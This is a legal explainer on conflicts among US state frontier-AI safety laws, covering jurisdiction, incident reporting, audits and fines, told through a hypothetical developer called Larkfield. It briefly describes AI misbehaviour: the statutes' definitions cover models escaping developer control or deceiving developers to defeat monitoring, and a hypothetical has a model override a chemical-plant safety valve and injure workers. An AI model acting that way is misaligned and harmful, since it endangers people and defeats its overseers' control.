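# When US states adopt incompatible rules for frontier AI: courts, conflicts of law and constitutional limits

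## How power over a company is divided among the states

In the United States, the federal government and the fifty states each make law, and a company that does business nationwide has to obey all of them. For most products this causes little trouble, because Congress has set a national rule or the states' rules are much alike. But Congress has passed no general AI statute, and states have begun to set their own rules for the most powerful AI models. In September 2025 California enacted a safety law for the companies that build these models. New York followed in December, and in 2026 Illinois approved a law that is stricter in at least one respect. If these laws conflict, no national rule determines which one a company must follow, and courts have to use older constitutional doctrines to decide how far one state's authority over the company reaches.

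### Frontier developers, and an invented one

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models above a computing or cost threshold set in a statute. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares six state bills with European and voluntary rules as they stood in June 2026. The state bills often set thresholds for the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as well as for the cost of the computing or the company's revenue. A developer above the threshold must write a safety framework describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. It must also carry out the assessment, take measures against the risks it finds, and publish the framework, though it may redact commercially sensitive parts.

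Few companies cross such a threshold, because training at that scale takes chips and data centers that few can pay for. Representative Scott Franklin, who is co-sponsoring a federal bill on these models, refers to "the handful of companies" that develop them in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) lists four that an earlier federal draft would have subjected to audits: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, and Google has its headquarters in nearby Mountain View. Much of the industry is therefore based in California, and most other states that want to regulate frontier AI are regulating companies based elsewhere. Because there are so few firms, a rule that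 binds them in one state can also change their products everywhere.

Larkfield, a hypothetical company, has its headquarters in San Francisco, trains its model in Texas and sells it in every state. A user in New York misuses the model to harm someone in Illinois. Every state is linked to Larkfield through its customers, but four have additional links: California through the managers who decide what to release, Texas through the training, New York through the wrongdoer and Illinois through the victim.

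### Why each state may regulate, and what Congress could change

American lawyers call a state's general authority to protect its residents the police power. The term has little to do with police officers. It is older than organized police forces, as LSU Law's *The Police Power* explains, and in the colonies it covered matters such as tanneries that fouled the water, the sale of bad food, and the quarantine of people with infectious diseases. The states kept much of this authority under the Constitution. An encyclopedia entry from 2006, *Police Power*, defines it as the authority to pass laws for the health, safety and welfare of citizens, and adds that the federal government has no such general power. Congress must base each statute on a particular power in the Constitution, very often its power to regulate commerce among the states. A state legislature can pass an AI safety law without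 a specific grant of power, as long as the Constitution doesn't forbid the law.

A state keeps this authority even when its law has effects elsewhere. Chief Justice John Marshall accepted in 1824 that state inspection, quarantine and health laws could have "a remote and considerable influence on commerce" in other states. The Supreme Court's main modern statement is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), which upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs whose mothers had lived in very small stalls. California imports almost all its pork, so by the producers' own estimate most of the cost would fall on firms in other states. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote in the opinion that companies that sell in various states "must normally comply with the laws of those various States." There are exceptions to this rule, and they make up much of the law that matters to Larkfield.

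Federal law is one large exception. Under Article VI of the Constitution, a valid federal statute overrides conflicting state law. Lawyers call this preemption. Congress can set a minimum and let the states add to it, or set a single national standard and bar them from going further.

Congress cannot preempt state laws by debating bills. In the pork case, Gorsuch listed four bills from 2015 to 2019 as examples of attempts to displace laws like California's, but none had passed, so none preempted California's law. Federal AI legislation is at the same stage. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026 but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. In November three representatives published an outline of another bill, which its lead sponsor called "a floor – not a ceiling" in a release from the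 Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Democrats won both chambers in that month's midterm elections. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, think the new Congress could produce a federal standard, but do not expect the elections to end the patchwork of state laws.

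President Donald Trump tried to move sooner by signing an executive order against state AI laws on December 11, 2025. It directs the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones. Commerce may also recommend withholding certain federal funds from the states concerned. The order displaced no state law, as the law firm Cooley pointed out in *Showdown*. The task force still has to persuade a judge that a given law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law. Courts can also review whether such an order is a constitutional use of the president's authority, as Sehgal (2026) reminded Vermont's legislators in *AI Executive Order Presentation*.

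Even where Congress has not legislated, the states are not entirely free to do so. For well over a century, the Supreme Court has read the commerce power as implicitly banning certain state laws, above all those that favor local businesses over outsiders. In the pork case, the Court urged "extreme caution" in extending that ban.

### Making a rule, trying a defendant, enforcing the result

Lawyers who deal with disputes between countries divide jurisdiction into three powers, and the division works just as well for an American state's jurisdiction over a company. The American Society of International Law's *Jurisdictional, Preliminary, and Procedural Concerns* (2014), a guide for judges, gives the standard terms. Jurisdiction to prescribe is a state's power to make its law apply to some person or conduct. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is its power to put someone through the process of its courts.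 Jurisdiction to enforce is its power to compel obedience or punish disobedience.

The first power can extend to conduct outside the state. In 1911 Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes held that a state may punish someone for acts done elsewhere if he meant them to cause harm inside the state and they did. The man in that case was in Illinois, and Michigan wanted to try him for a fraud on its government. Holmes added that the state could punish him only "if the state should succeed in getting him within its power." Michigan could make the rule, but it still had to bring the man into its courts. In 1945 the federal judge Learned Hand called it settled law that a country may impose liability for conduct abroad that has consequences within its borders.

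The second power depends on the defendant's own connection with the state. Under the constitutional guarantee of due process, a court may bind an absent defendant only if the defendant has "minimum contacts" with the state, a test the Supreme Court set out in 1945. The third power is mainly territorial, as two examples from the American Society of International Law show. American authorities may collect on a foreign judgment from property in the United States even if no American court could have heard the original case, but they may not seize property abroad to satisfy an American judgment, even if the American court had jurisdiction to give it.

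Suppose the Illinois victim sues Larkfield in Chicago. Illinois's legislature may well have the power to make developers pay for harm that their models help to cause in the state, but the Chicago court's power to bind Larkfield depends separately on what Larkfield has done in or toward Illinois. If the victim wins ten million dollars and Larkfield keeps its money in San Francisco, Illinois officials cannot seize it, so the victim has to take the judgment to a California court. The Constitution requires that court to enforce at least an ordinary award of damages, whereas enforcement in another country would depend largely on that country's willingness. A fine that Illinois itself had imposed would be a harder case.

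The three powers also explain why calling Larkfield "a California company" settles so little. A California court can hear a case against Larkfield, and California officials can reach its offices and bank accounts. But other states' rules may also apply to what Larkfield does. A judge in San Francisco may have to decide the victim's claim under Illinois law.

### Conflicts between states and conflicts with Washington

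Under the Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. If Congress passed a statute forbidding states to require outside audits of AI models, Illinois's audit requirement would give way. There could be long arguments over what Congress meant and whether it had the power to pass the statute, but once those were settled, it would be clear which law applied.

Neither Illinois nor California outranks the other. The law professor Allan Erbsen, whom Ballotpedia's *Horizontal federalism* quotes, describes the task as coordinating "fifty coequal states that must peaceably coexist." The Constitution handles this through separate provisions. *Interstate Relations*, another encyclopedia entry, lists provisions on agreements between states, disputes between them, respect for one another's laws and judgments, the treatment of one another's citizens and the return of fugitives. None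 of these makes one state's AI law superior to another's, though a court can hold that a state has exceeded its powers or that a particular claim falls under one state's law and not the other's.

The plaintiff's identity is a poor guide to whether a conflict is between a state and the federal government or among the states. The Justice Department's task force could sue a state because its law contradicts a federal statute. It could also sue because the law burdens trade among the states, which is a conflict between that state and the others even though the federal government brings the suit.

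### Three degrees of incompatibility

Two state laws can differ without being hard to obey together. In the mildest case, they impose duplicate duties and a company has to comply twice. According to CSIS, New York requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California's deadline depends on how serious the incident is. After an accident with its model, Larkfield would file one report in New York and another in California, perhaps on different days. Duplicate filing is a nuisance and an expense, and the expense could become large with fifty states, but the company can still file every report.

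A stricter rule has a different effect. Illinois requires developers to hire outside auditors, while California and New York only require them to disclose whether they have used any. Larkfield can comply with all three states' laws by having the audit done and disclosing it, but Illinois has then decided how Larkfield checks a model that people use in every state. Texas may have chosen to leave developers alone. Larkfield can still have the audit done without breaking Texas law, because Texas doesn't forbid audits, but Texas loses the practical benefit of its choice. Most political complaints about a "patchwork" concern this second degree at least as much as any true conflict between legal requirements.

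Two state laws contradict each other when obeying one means breaking the other. Suppose one state required Larkfield to publish the full results of its tests of whether its AI could help someone build a biological weapon, and another made it an offense to publish details that could help someone do so. If each law covered publication anywhere, Larkfield could not comply with both, however much it spent. The duties that CSIS compared follow a common pattern, differ mainly in scope, deadlines and strictness, and do not contradict each other. Contradiction between frontier AI laws is so far only a possibility, but states have already enacted laws directed against each other in other fields, including abortion.

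The severity of a conflict also depends on whether the company can follow each state's rules only in that state. Larkfield could have its model refuse a request from users in one state and answer it for users in another. It could hardly train the same model under two incompatible sets of rules, and a document on the open internet is public in all fifty states. Larkfield may therefore be able to engineer its way around a conflict over what the chatbot tells users, but it could resolve one over training or publication only by building a second model or leaving a state.

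### The doctrines that apply to Larkfield

Courts resolve these conflicts using several bodies of law. Personal jurisdiction, a court's power to bind a particular defendant, determines whether the Illinois victim can sue Larkfield in Illinois. The court then uses choice-of-law rules to decide whether the law of Illinois, New York, California or Texas governs the claim.

Larkfield might instead challenge a state's statute directly. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* defines the dormant commerce clause as a bar on state laws that unduly restrict interstate commerce. Part of that doctrine is Pike balancing, named after a 1970 Supreme Court case, under which a court strikes down an even-handed law if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. Extraterritoriality is one state's regulation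 of conduct in another, such as an Illinois rule about training in Texas. Lawyers also use the word for the doctrine that limits such regulation. Legislatures try to stay within these limits by writing a territorial scope clause, which ties a statute to the state, for example by confining it to models that developers offer to the state's residents.

Full faith and credit is each state's constitutional duty to respect other states' laws and, much more strictly, their court judgments. Under it, a court in San Francisco would have to enforce the victim's award from Chicago. A shield law forbids a state's officials and courts to help another state punish conduct that is lawful in their own. Geographic separation is a business practice, not a legal doctrine, in which the company offers a different version of its service, or none, depending on which state the user is in.

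## What the state frontier laws require and where they differ

In early December 2026, Larkfield has to obey only one state frontier law, California's. That law has been in force since the start of 2026, according to *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* (UC Davis Graduate School of Management). New York's and Illinois's laws will also take effect on January 1, 2027, though Illinois delays its most demanding duties until 2028. Larkfield's lawyers will recognize most of the text of the two new laws, because both states copied long passages from California's.

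### The duties all three share

The original state frontier law is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025). New York's law is the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, in the version the governor signed in March 2026. Illinois's law is the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties and the main fines apply only to large frontier developers. Suppose Larkfield's revenue was $2 billion, well above the threshold.

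The laws address catastrophic risk, which they define in nearly identical words as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user. The definition therefore excludes harms such as a chatbot giving bad medical advice to a thousand people, however large the total harm.

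A large developer must publish a safety framework that covers ten topics, including how it decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its own models inside the company. It must review the framework every year and explain any material change within 30 days. It must also follow the framework, and a state can fine it if it doesn't. With each new model, it must publish a transparency report that includes summaries of its risk assessments. About every three months, it must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use.

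Under all three laws, the company writes its own standard, and the state checks that the company has published and followed it. None of the laws sets a level of danger above which a company may not train or release a model. A company can satisfy two states that both require disclosure much more easily than two states that set different limits on which models are permitted.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
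|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |
| Recipient of incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Ordinary deadline for an incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
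| Statement of ownership and contacts | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection in the law | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who sues for the fine | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Territorial scope clause | None | Models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State" | None for the law as a whole |

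### How New York and Illinois came to copy California

In July 2025 the states seemed to be heading in different directions. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) compared bills in California, New York and Michigan and took their differences as a sign that the debate was not settled. New York's legislature had just passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred the release of models posing certain risks. That version also defined frontier models more narrowly. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the definition required more than $100 million in computing costs as well as 10^26 operations.

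Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected in a memorandum that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity." She had already agreed with the legislature on changes, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes as aligning the act with California's. The amendments, which she signed on March 27, 2026, repealed and replaced the whole article. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that the new version closely tracks California's SB 53 but diverges in a few important ways. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI Laws*, emphasize the "overwhelming convergence" over the differences.

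The copying is plain in the texts. All three laws provide that a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage, and three legislatures are unlikely to have put this the same way by chance. New York also seems to have copied a cross-reference that no longer fits. California's exemption of internal risk assessment summaries from its public records law refers to the transparency section, which contains the duty to send them. New York moved that duty to its reporting section, but its exemption still refers to the transparency section.

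Illinois took its definitions and framework from California. Its 72-hour deadline and ownership statement match New York's, including the requirement that a privately held developer name any owner with a stake above 5 percent.

California, New York and Illinois all considered requiring audits, but only Illinois enacted the requirement. A draft of California's SB 53 would have required annual outside audits from 2030, to give a young auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The enacted law has no audit requirement. New York lawmakers first passed an audit requirement, but negotiators removed it after months of talks heavily influenced by industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Illinois kept its requirement despite strong lobbying against it, which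 Anthropic and OpenAI did not join, and Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on July 6, 2026.

New York's ban on risky releases would have caused a more serious conflict than any of the rules that remain. Larkfield might have been able to release a model in California after publishing the right documents, but not in New York. It could still have obeyed both states by keeping the model out of New York, but it would have had to design its service to differ by state. Now that New York has dropped the ban, one set of documents could satisfy most of the three states' requirements.

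Lawyers have therefore begun to describe the three laws as a single standard. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) refers to a "de facto national compliance standard," and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes "essentially a national framework." Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois that Illinois lawmakers estimated the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market. Both phrases describe what companies will probably do. Officials in Texas or Ohio cannot enforce any of the three laws, and if California repealed its own, Larkfield's duties there would end regardless of what New York did.

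### What New York and Illinois added

From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois without filing a statement with the state. The statement lists the company's names and addresses, its significant owners and three contacts for officials. Filing is mostly paperwork, but the rule has the form of a license because it makes filing a condition of operating lawfully. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day. Both states also divide the cost of running the law among the large developers, and there are so few of them that each will pay a noticeable share.

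New York requires a developer's framework to describe "in detail" how it handles each topic, while California and Illinois require only a description of its approach. New York's new office may also consider further reporting and publication requirements by regulation, so the state's rules could diverge from California's without another vote of the legislature. However, New York exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities in the state, an exemption that would not cover a university in Massachusetts. California has no such exemption.

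Illinois's audit requirement begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Each year the developer must hire an outside auditor, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must give the auditor any material reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements on frameworks and disclosure, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

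An auditor could find Larkfield in full compliance with a weak framework, because the audit checks whether the company followed its framework and the law lets the company decide most of what the framework says. Still, the audit is the only requirement in the three laws that brings an outsider into the company with access to confidential material.

### One accident, three reports

Suppose Larkfield's model is helping run a chemical plant in Illinois when Larkfield loses control of it. The model overrides a safety valve, and two workers are injured. At 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, Larkfield's engineers in San Francisco have enough evidence to believe this happened.

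All three laws require a report of a "critical safety incident" and list the same four kinds. The first is the theft or alteration of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, if it results in death or injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The third is a loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model's use of deception, outside a test, to defeat its developer's monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The accident at the plant is a loss of control that caused injury, so it counts under all three laws. If the model had destroyed $900 million of equipment without deceiving its developer or hurting anyone, probably none of the three would require a report.

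All three states give Larkfield 24 hours, until 9 a.m. on Tuesday, to tell an appropriate authority if people are still in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The authority does not have to belong to the state that made the rule, so a single call to the emergency services near the plant may satisfy all three states' rules.

Larkfield must next send an ordinary report to New York's office by 9 a.m. on Thursday, March 4. By the same deadline, it must report to both Illinois's emergency agency and the state's Attorney General. Its report to California's Office of Emergency Services is due by Tuesday, March 16.

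The reporting periods may start at different times, however. Illinois counts from when the company learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. California counts from "discovering" the incident, which Larkfield could argue happened only when its engineers confirmed the cause. New York's text gives two starting points joined by "or": reasonable belief, and the company's own determination that an incident occurred. If the engineers suspected a loss of control on Monday and confirmed it on Friday, Larkfield would already be late in Illinois but could argue that it was still on time in New York.

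In practice, Larkfield would write one report by Thursday, send it to all three states, and correct it later, which all three allow. California's longer deadline would therefore help Larkfield little.

If Larkfield tells nobody, the maximum fine for a first offense is $1 million in each state, or $3 million in all, which is 0.15 percent of its revenue. If it hid a second accident the next year, California could fine it up to another $1 million and the other two states up to $3 million each, for a total of $7 million for the second accident. These sums count each hidden accident as one violation per state, but the laws contain no rule for counting violations, and an attorney general might treat a missed 24-hour warning as a separate one. A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue has the same duty to report, but the section on fines in each law covers only large developers.

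These amounts are small for companies of this size. A developer that stays silent probably faces larger risks from a public lawsuit by a state and from injured people, who could use the evidence in their own lawsuits.

### Which models each law covers

New York's territorial scope clause excludes very little, because it covers any frontier model that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in the state. Under all three laws, deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. A single paying customer in the state would therefore seem to be enough to bring a model under New York's law.

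The clause also applies to the model rather than to particular conduct, so the act covers Larkfield's model in general once New Yorkers can use it. Larkfield must report the Illinois accident to New York even though no New Yorker was hurt, the managers were in California and the training took place in Texas. New York could have narrowed the law by limiting the duty to incidents that harm people in the state.

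Illinois's law has a similar territorial limit only in its section on ownership statements, which covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates "in whole or in part in this State." Its sections on frameworks, audits and incidents have no such limit. California's SB 53 has none at all. Read literally, it would apply to a developer in Tokyo that had never had a customer or an office in California.

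A court would be unlikely to read it that way, and the Constitution also limits what a state could do to such a company. The gap hardly matters for now, because any large American developer does business in all three states, but it would matter to a company trying to leave one. Under New York's clause, Larkfield could avoid the law by no longer offering the model there and keeping its development and operations elsewhere. Even then, a business customer in New Jersey might build the model into an app that New Yorkers use, and New York could argue that the model was still "operating" in the state. The text of California's law offers no comparable exit, and Larkfield could hardly use one because its headquarters are in San Francisco.

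### Federal rules can count, other states' rules cannot

None of the three states accepts compliance with another state's law in place of compliance with its own. Larkfield cannot answer an inquiry from Illinois by showing that it filed on time in New York. All three laws provide that their duties apply in addition to those under other laws.

In California and New York, developers can meet state incident-reporting requirements by following a designated federal standard. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose standards for reporting incidents are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that declares it will follow the federal standard, and does so, also meets California's, even if the federal document doesn't require any report to California. New York copied the arrangement but requires developers to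 send its office a copy of each federal report at the same time. In both states the arrangement covers only incident reports, so a developer that used it would still owe the state a framework and transparency reports.

Illinois's version has a broader effect because a developer that follows a designated federal rule is deemed to comply with the whole act, to the extent that it meets the federal standard. It is also harder to use because Illinois's agency can designate a federal rule only if the rule also requires independent audits substantially equivalent to Illinois's or stricter. If Congress passed a law that required prompt incident reports but no audits, and did not preempt state law, California and New York could accept compliance with that law in place of the reports they require, but Illinois could not.

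California's SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal agency. The New York and Illinois laws have no such exception. If a military contract forbade Larkfield to reveal an incident, it would not have to report the incident in California, but to avoid reporting it in New York or Illinois, it would have to argue that federal law overrides state law.

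### Colorado, Texas and Montana

Other states regulate AI without singling out the most powerful models. Colorado's 2024 law, SB 24-205, had no computing threshold. It required developers and users of AI in important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care against discrimination. The legislature postponed the law, which also drew a lawsuit, and in 2026 replaced it with SB 26-189, which also concerns automated decisions about people. This was part of a wider retreat in which lawmakers stepped back from broad measures, including efforts to hold developers accountable for bias, and returned with more targeted bills, according to *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (Levy, 2026).

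Built In, a technology news site, calls the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act and SB 53 the two most notable state AI laws. The Texas act took effect on January 1, 2026. It forbids developing or deploying AI with certain intentions, including encouraging self-harm or crime and discriminating unlawfully. It applies to anyone who does business in Texas, makes a product that Texans use, or develops or deploys an AI system there, and Larkfield does all three.

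The Texas act also gives a company a defense against liability if it discovers its own violation through testing, for example, or through an internal review while substantially following a recognized risk standard. The act names a standard from NIST, the federal standards agency, and allows other nationally or internationally recognized frameworks. Following a standard is not enough if the company did not discover the violation itself. The frontier laws require Larkfield to explain how it incorporates national and international standards into its safety framework, and the same internal work could help it use the Texas defense.

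Montana comes closest to declaring a policy against rules like Illinois's. Its 2025 right-to-compute law requires any government restriction on the private ownership or use of computing resources for lawful purposes to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. But the law limits Montana's own governments. It does not forbid Larkfield from hiring an auditor or publishing a framework, and it provides no defense against a fine in Chicago.

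### Protection from lawsuits

None of the three frontier laws protects a company from lawsuits because it complied. New York and Illinois expressly decline to give private people a right to sue over violations, but all three laws leave existing rights and remedies untouched. The injured workers could still sue Larkfield for negligence even if it had filed every report on time.

A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would change that. It would shield a developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer could also meet the publication requirement by agreeing to be bound by the European Union's safety and security requirements or by entering into a suitable agreement with a federal agency. None of the three enacted frontier laws accepts a European rule as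 a substitute.

Such a shield could produce a serious dispute between states over which law a court should apply to the victim's claim. But Larkfield would not face contradictory orders, because a state that protects it from having to pay damages does not forbid it to pay them.

### No true contradictions so far

The differences between the state laws are split almost evenly between two of the three degrees of incompatibility, duplicate duties and stricter rules, and none is a true contradiction.

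| Difference | Degree | How a developer can comply |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports go to different officials | Duplicate duty | Send the same facts to each |
| Three states want summaries of internal risk assessments | Duplicate duty | File in each state |
| New York and Illinois require ownership statements, renewed at different intervals | Duplicate duty | File in both and track the dates |
| California and Illinois have separate whistleblower rules | Duplicate duty | Adopt one policy that covers both |
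| Each state has its own conditions for accepting a federal rule | Duplicate duty | Make a separate declaration in each |
| Incident deadline of 72 hours or 15 days | Stricter rule | Report everywhere within 72 hours |
| New York wants more detail in the framework | Stricter rule | Write one framework to New York's standard |
| Illinois requires an audit | Stricter rule | Have the audit done |
| New York exempts some university research, and California exempts conflicting federal contracts | Stricter rule | Follow the law of the state without the exemption |
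| Colorado and Texas regulate other uses of AI | Stricter rule | Add their duties to those of the frontier laws |
| Montana limits its own power to restrict computing | Stricter rule | Obey the other states' laws |

The frontier laws also let developers redact published documents, which would help if one state ordered a developer to publish what another forbade it to reveal. All three allow redaction to protect public safety, and California's and New York's also allow redaction to comply with any federal or state law. Illinois's clause is almost the same, but it refers to "State" law with a capital letter, which in the rest of the act means Illinois, so Larkfield might have to rely on the public safety ground there instead.

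Colorado's 2024 law and Texas's law came closer to contradicting each other. Colorado defined discrimination to include unlawful effects on a group, whatever the developer intended. Texas's law requires intent and provides that unequal effects alone do not prove it. If a developer had adjusted a hiring model's scores by race to even out its results in Colorado, Texas might have treated the adjustment as intentional discrimination. But the developer could usually have reduced the disparity another way, such as by using better data or removing an unreliable factor, so the laws did not make it impossible to comply with both.

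The frontier laws are more likely to diverge in strictness than to start contradicting each other. All three states have so far left what a safety framework promises largely to the company. In May, Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced a bill (New York State Senate, 2026) that would change this in New York by setting minimum standards for what a framework must contain. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to change the definitions that New York and Illinois copied. If California's legislature raised its computing threshold and the other two states kept theirs, some developers would have duties in New York and Illinois but none under California's SB 53.

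## Which courts can hear a case against an out-of-state developer, and what they can order

To collect a fine under one of the frontier laws, an attorney general has to sue in a court with personal jurisdiction over the developer. That requirement is easy to meet when the company has customers in every state. The law is much less settled on how far the court may then go in punishing the company or controlling its conduct. The question became urgent in 2026, when Florida and then other plaintiffs asked state courts to stop developers from building new models.

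### Home courts

A court with general jurisdiction can hear any claim against a defendant, even if the events had nothing to do with the state. In *Daimler AG v. Bauman* (2014), the Supreme Court limited this power, with rare exceptions, to the states where a corporation is "at home," meaning the state that chartered it and the state where it has its principal place of business. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI names five of the company's entities, all formed in Delaware and run from San Francisco. If Larkfield also has a Delaware charter, the Illinois victim can sue it in Delaware or California. Larkfield's data centers in Texas do not make that state its home, regardless of how many it runs there.

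### Courts where the company does business

Specific jurisdiction covers only claims connected to what the defendant did in or toward the state. The defendant must have deliberately done business there, the claim must "arise out of or relate to" that business, and hearing the case there must be fair.

The Supreme Court explained the second condition in *Ford Motor Co. v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021). A crash in Montana killed the driver of a Ford Explorer, and a crash in Minnesota injured a passenger in a Crown Victoria. Ford had built both cars elsewhere and first sold them in other states, and later owners had brought them in. Ford argued that the state courts lacked jurisdiction because its business in Montana and Minnesota had not caused the accidents. The Court held that jurisdiction did not require that causal link, and that the cases were sufficiently connected to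 Ford's business in both states because it had advertised, sold and serviced the same models there for years.

The Illinois victim's case is similar, except that the person who misused Larkfield's model was in New York. An argument that Larkfield's Illinois sales had nothing to do with the attack would probably fail, since Ford's local sales hadn't included those two cars either. A New York court could probably also hear the claim, because the user got access to the model there. So could a Texas court, if the victim argued that Larkfield had trained the model carelessly. Courts in all four states linked to the case may therefore be able to hear it, and each would still have to decide which state's law to apply.

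However, an Illinois court could not hear every claim from around the country. In *Bristol-Myers Squibb v. Superior Court* (2017), the Supreme Court barred California courts from hearing the claims of people from other states who had neither bought nor taken the company's drug in California, even though Californians were suing over the same drug.

The *Ford* opinion left open how these rules apply to internet transactions. The federal appeals court for California and eight other western states addressed this in *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025). Brandon Briskin, a Californian, bought athletic wear from an online store on his iPhone. Shopify, which processed the payment, put software and a tracking cookie on the phone, and Briskin sued over its use of his data. A trial judge and a panel of three appeals judges found no jurisdiction, but a larger panel reversed them (Duane Morris, *En Banc Ninth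 Circuit Decision Could Significantly Increase Possible Forums*, 2025). The larger panel dropped an earlier requirement of "differential targeting," under which a platform had to target California specifically, not just serve it along with everywhere else. It also found a direct causal link between Shopify's conduct and Briskin's claims, according to the law firm Proskauer (2025).

In *Ninth Circuit Takes a Wrecking Ball to Internet Personal Jurisdiction Law* (2025), the law professor Eric Goldman criticized the ruling, worried that any website might have to defend itself anywhere. That worry applies less to Larkfield, which signs up paying users in each state and exchanges messages with them for months. Under *Briskin*, Larkfield couldn't avoid jurisdiction by showing that it treats Californians and Idahoans alike. A developer that only posted a model's weights online for free, with no accounts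 or revenue, would have a better argument, particularly in states outside the Ninth Circuit.

### Consent by registration

A company can also consent to jurisdiction, sometimes just by registering to do business in a state. Pennsylvania requires out-of-state corporations to register and treats registration as consent to general jurisdiction. Robert Mallory sued the Norfolk Southern railroad there over his cancer, although he had worked for it in Ohio and Virginia and its home was Virginia. In *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern* (2023), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that the Pennsylvania rule does not violate due process. Justice Samuel Alito cast the fifth vote but suggested that the rule might violate the dormant commerce clause, an argument the railroad could still make.

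If Larkfield has registered in Pennsylvania, the Illinois victim might therefore sue it in Philadelphia, over an injury with no connection to the city. Few states have such a rule. New York's highest court refused in 2021 to read one into the state's registration law, federal courts have interpreted Texas's law the same way, and Illinois adopted one in 2025 only for suits over toxic substances. *Mallory* mostly helps private plaintiffs looking for a favorable court, and an attorney general suing over harm to the state's own residents seldom needs it.

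### Fines for conduct in other states

A court with power over Larkfield still can't punish it for everything it does. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), an Alabama doctor discovered that BMW had repainted his new car before selling it to him. BMW's policy of not disclosing minor repairs was lawful in many states. The jury set his loss at $4,000 and added $4 million as punishment, or about $4,000 for each of the roughly 1,000 repainted cars BMW had sold nationwide, only 14 of them in Alabama. Alabama's supreme court halved the punitive award, and the US Supreme Court threw out the rest as grossly excessive. It held that a state may not impose penalties to change a company's lawful conduct in other states.

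*State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) strengthened the rule. A Utah jury had awarded $145 million in punitive damages against an insurer, largely on evidence of its practices around the country. The Supreme Court held that Utah could not punish conduct that may have been lawful where it occurred, and that a state generally has no legitimate interest in punishing unlawful acts committed in other states either. Plaintiffs can still use a company's out-of-state conduct to show that it acted deliberately, as long as that conduct relates to the harm they suffered.

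Suppose Larkfield misled all 20 million of its users, 800,000 of them in Illinois, and an Illinois court imposes a penalty of $100 per user. The penalty is $80 million if the court counts only users in Illinois and $2 billion if it counts all of them. The extra $1.92 billion would punish Larkfield for its dealings with people in other states. Both Supreme Court cases concerned punitive damages, and courts often review fines set by statute more leniently, but the territorial limit should apply whether a jury or a legislature chose the amount.

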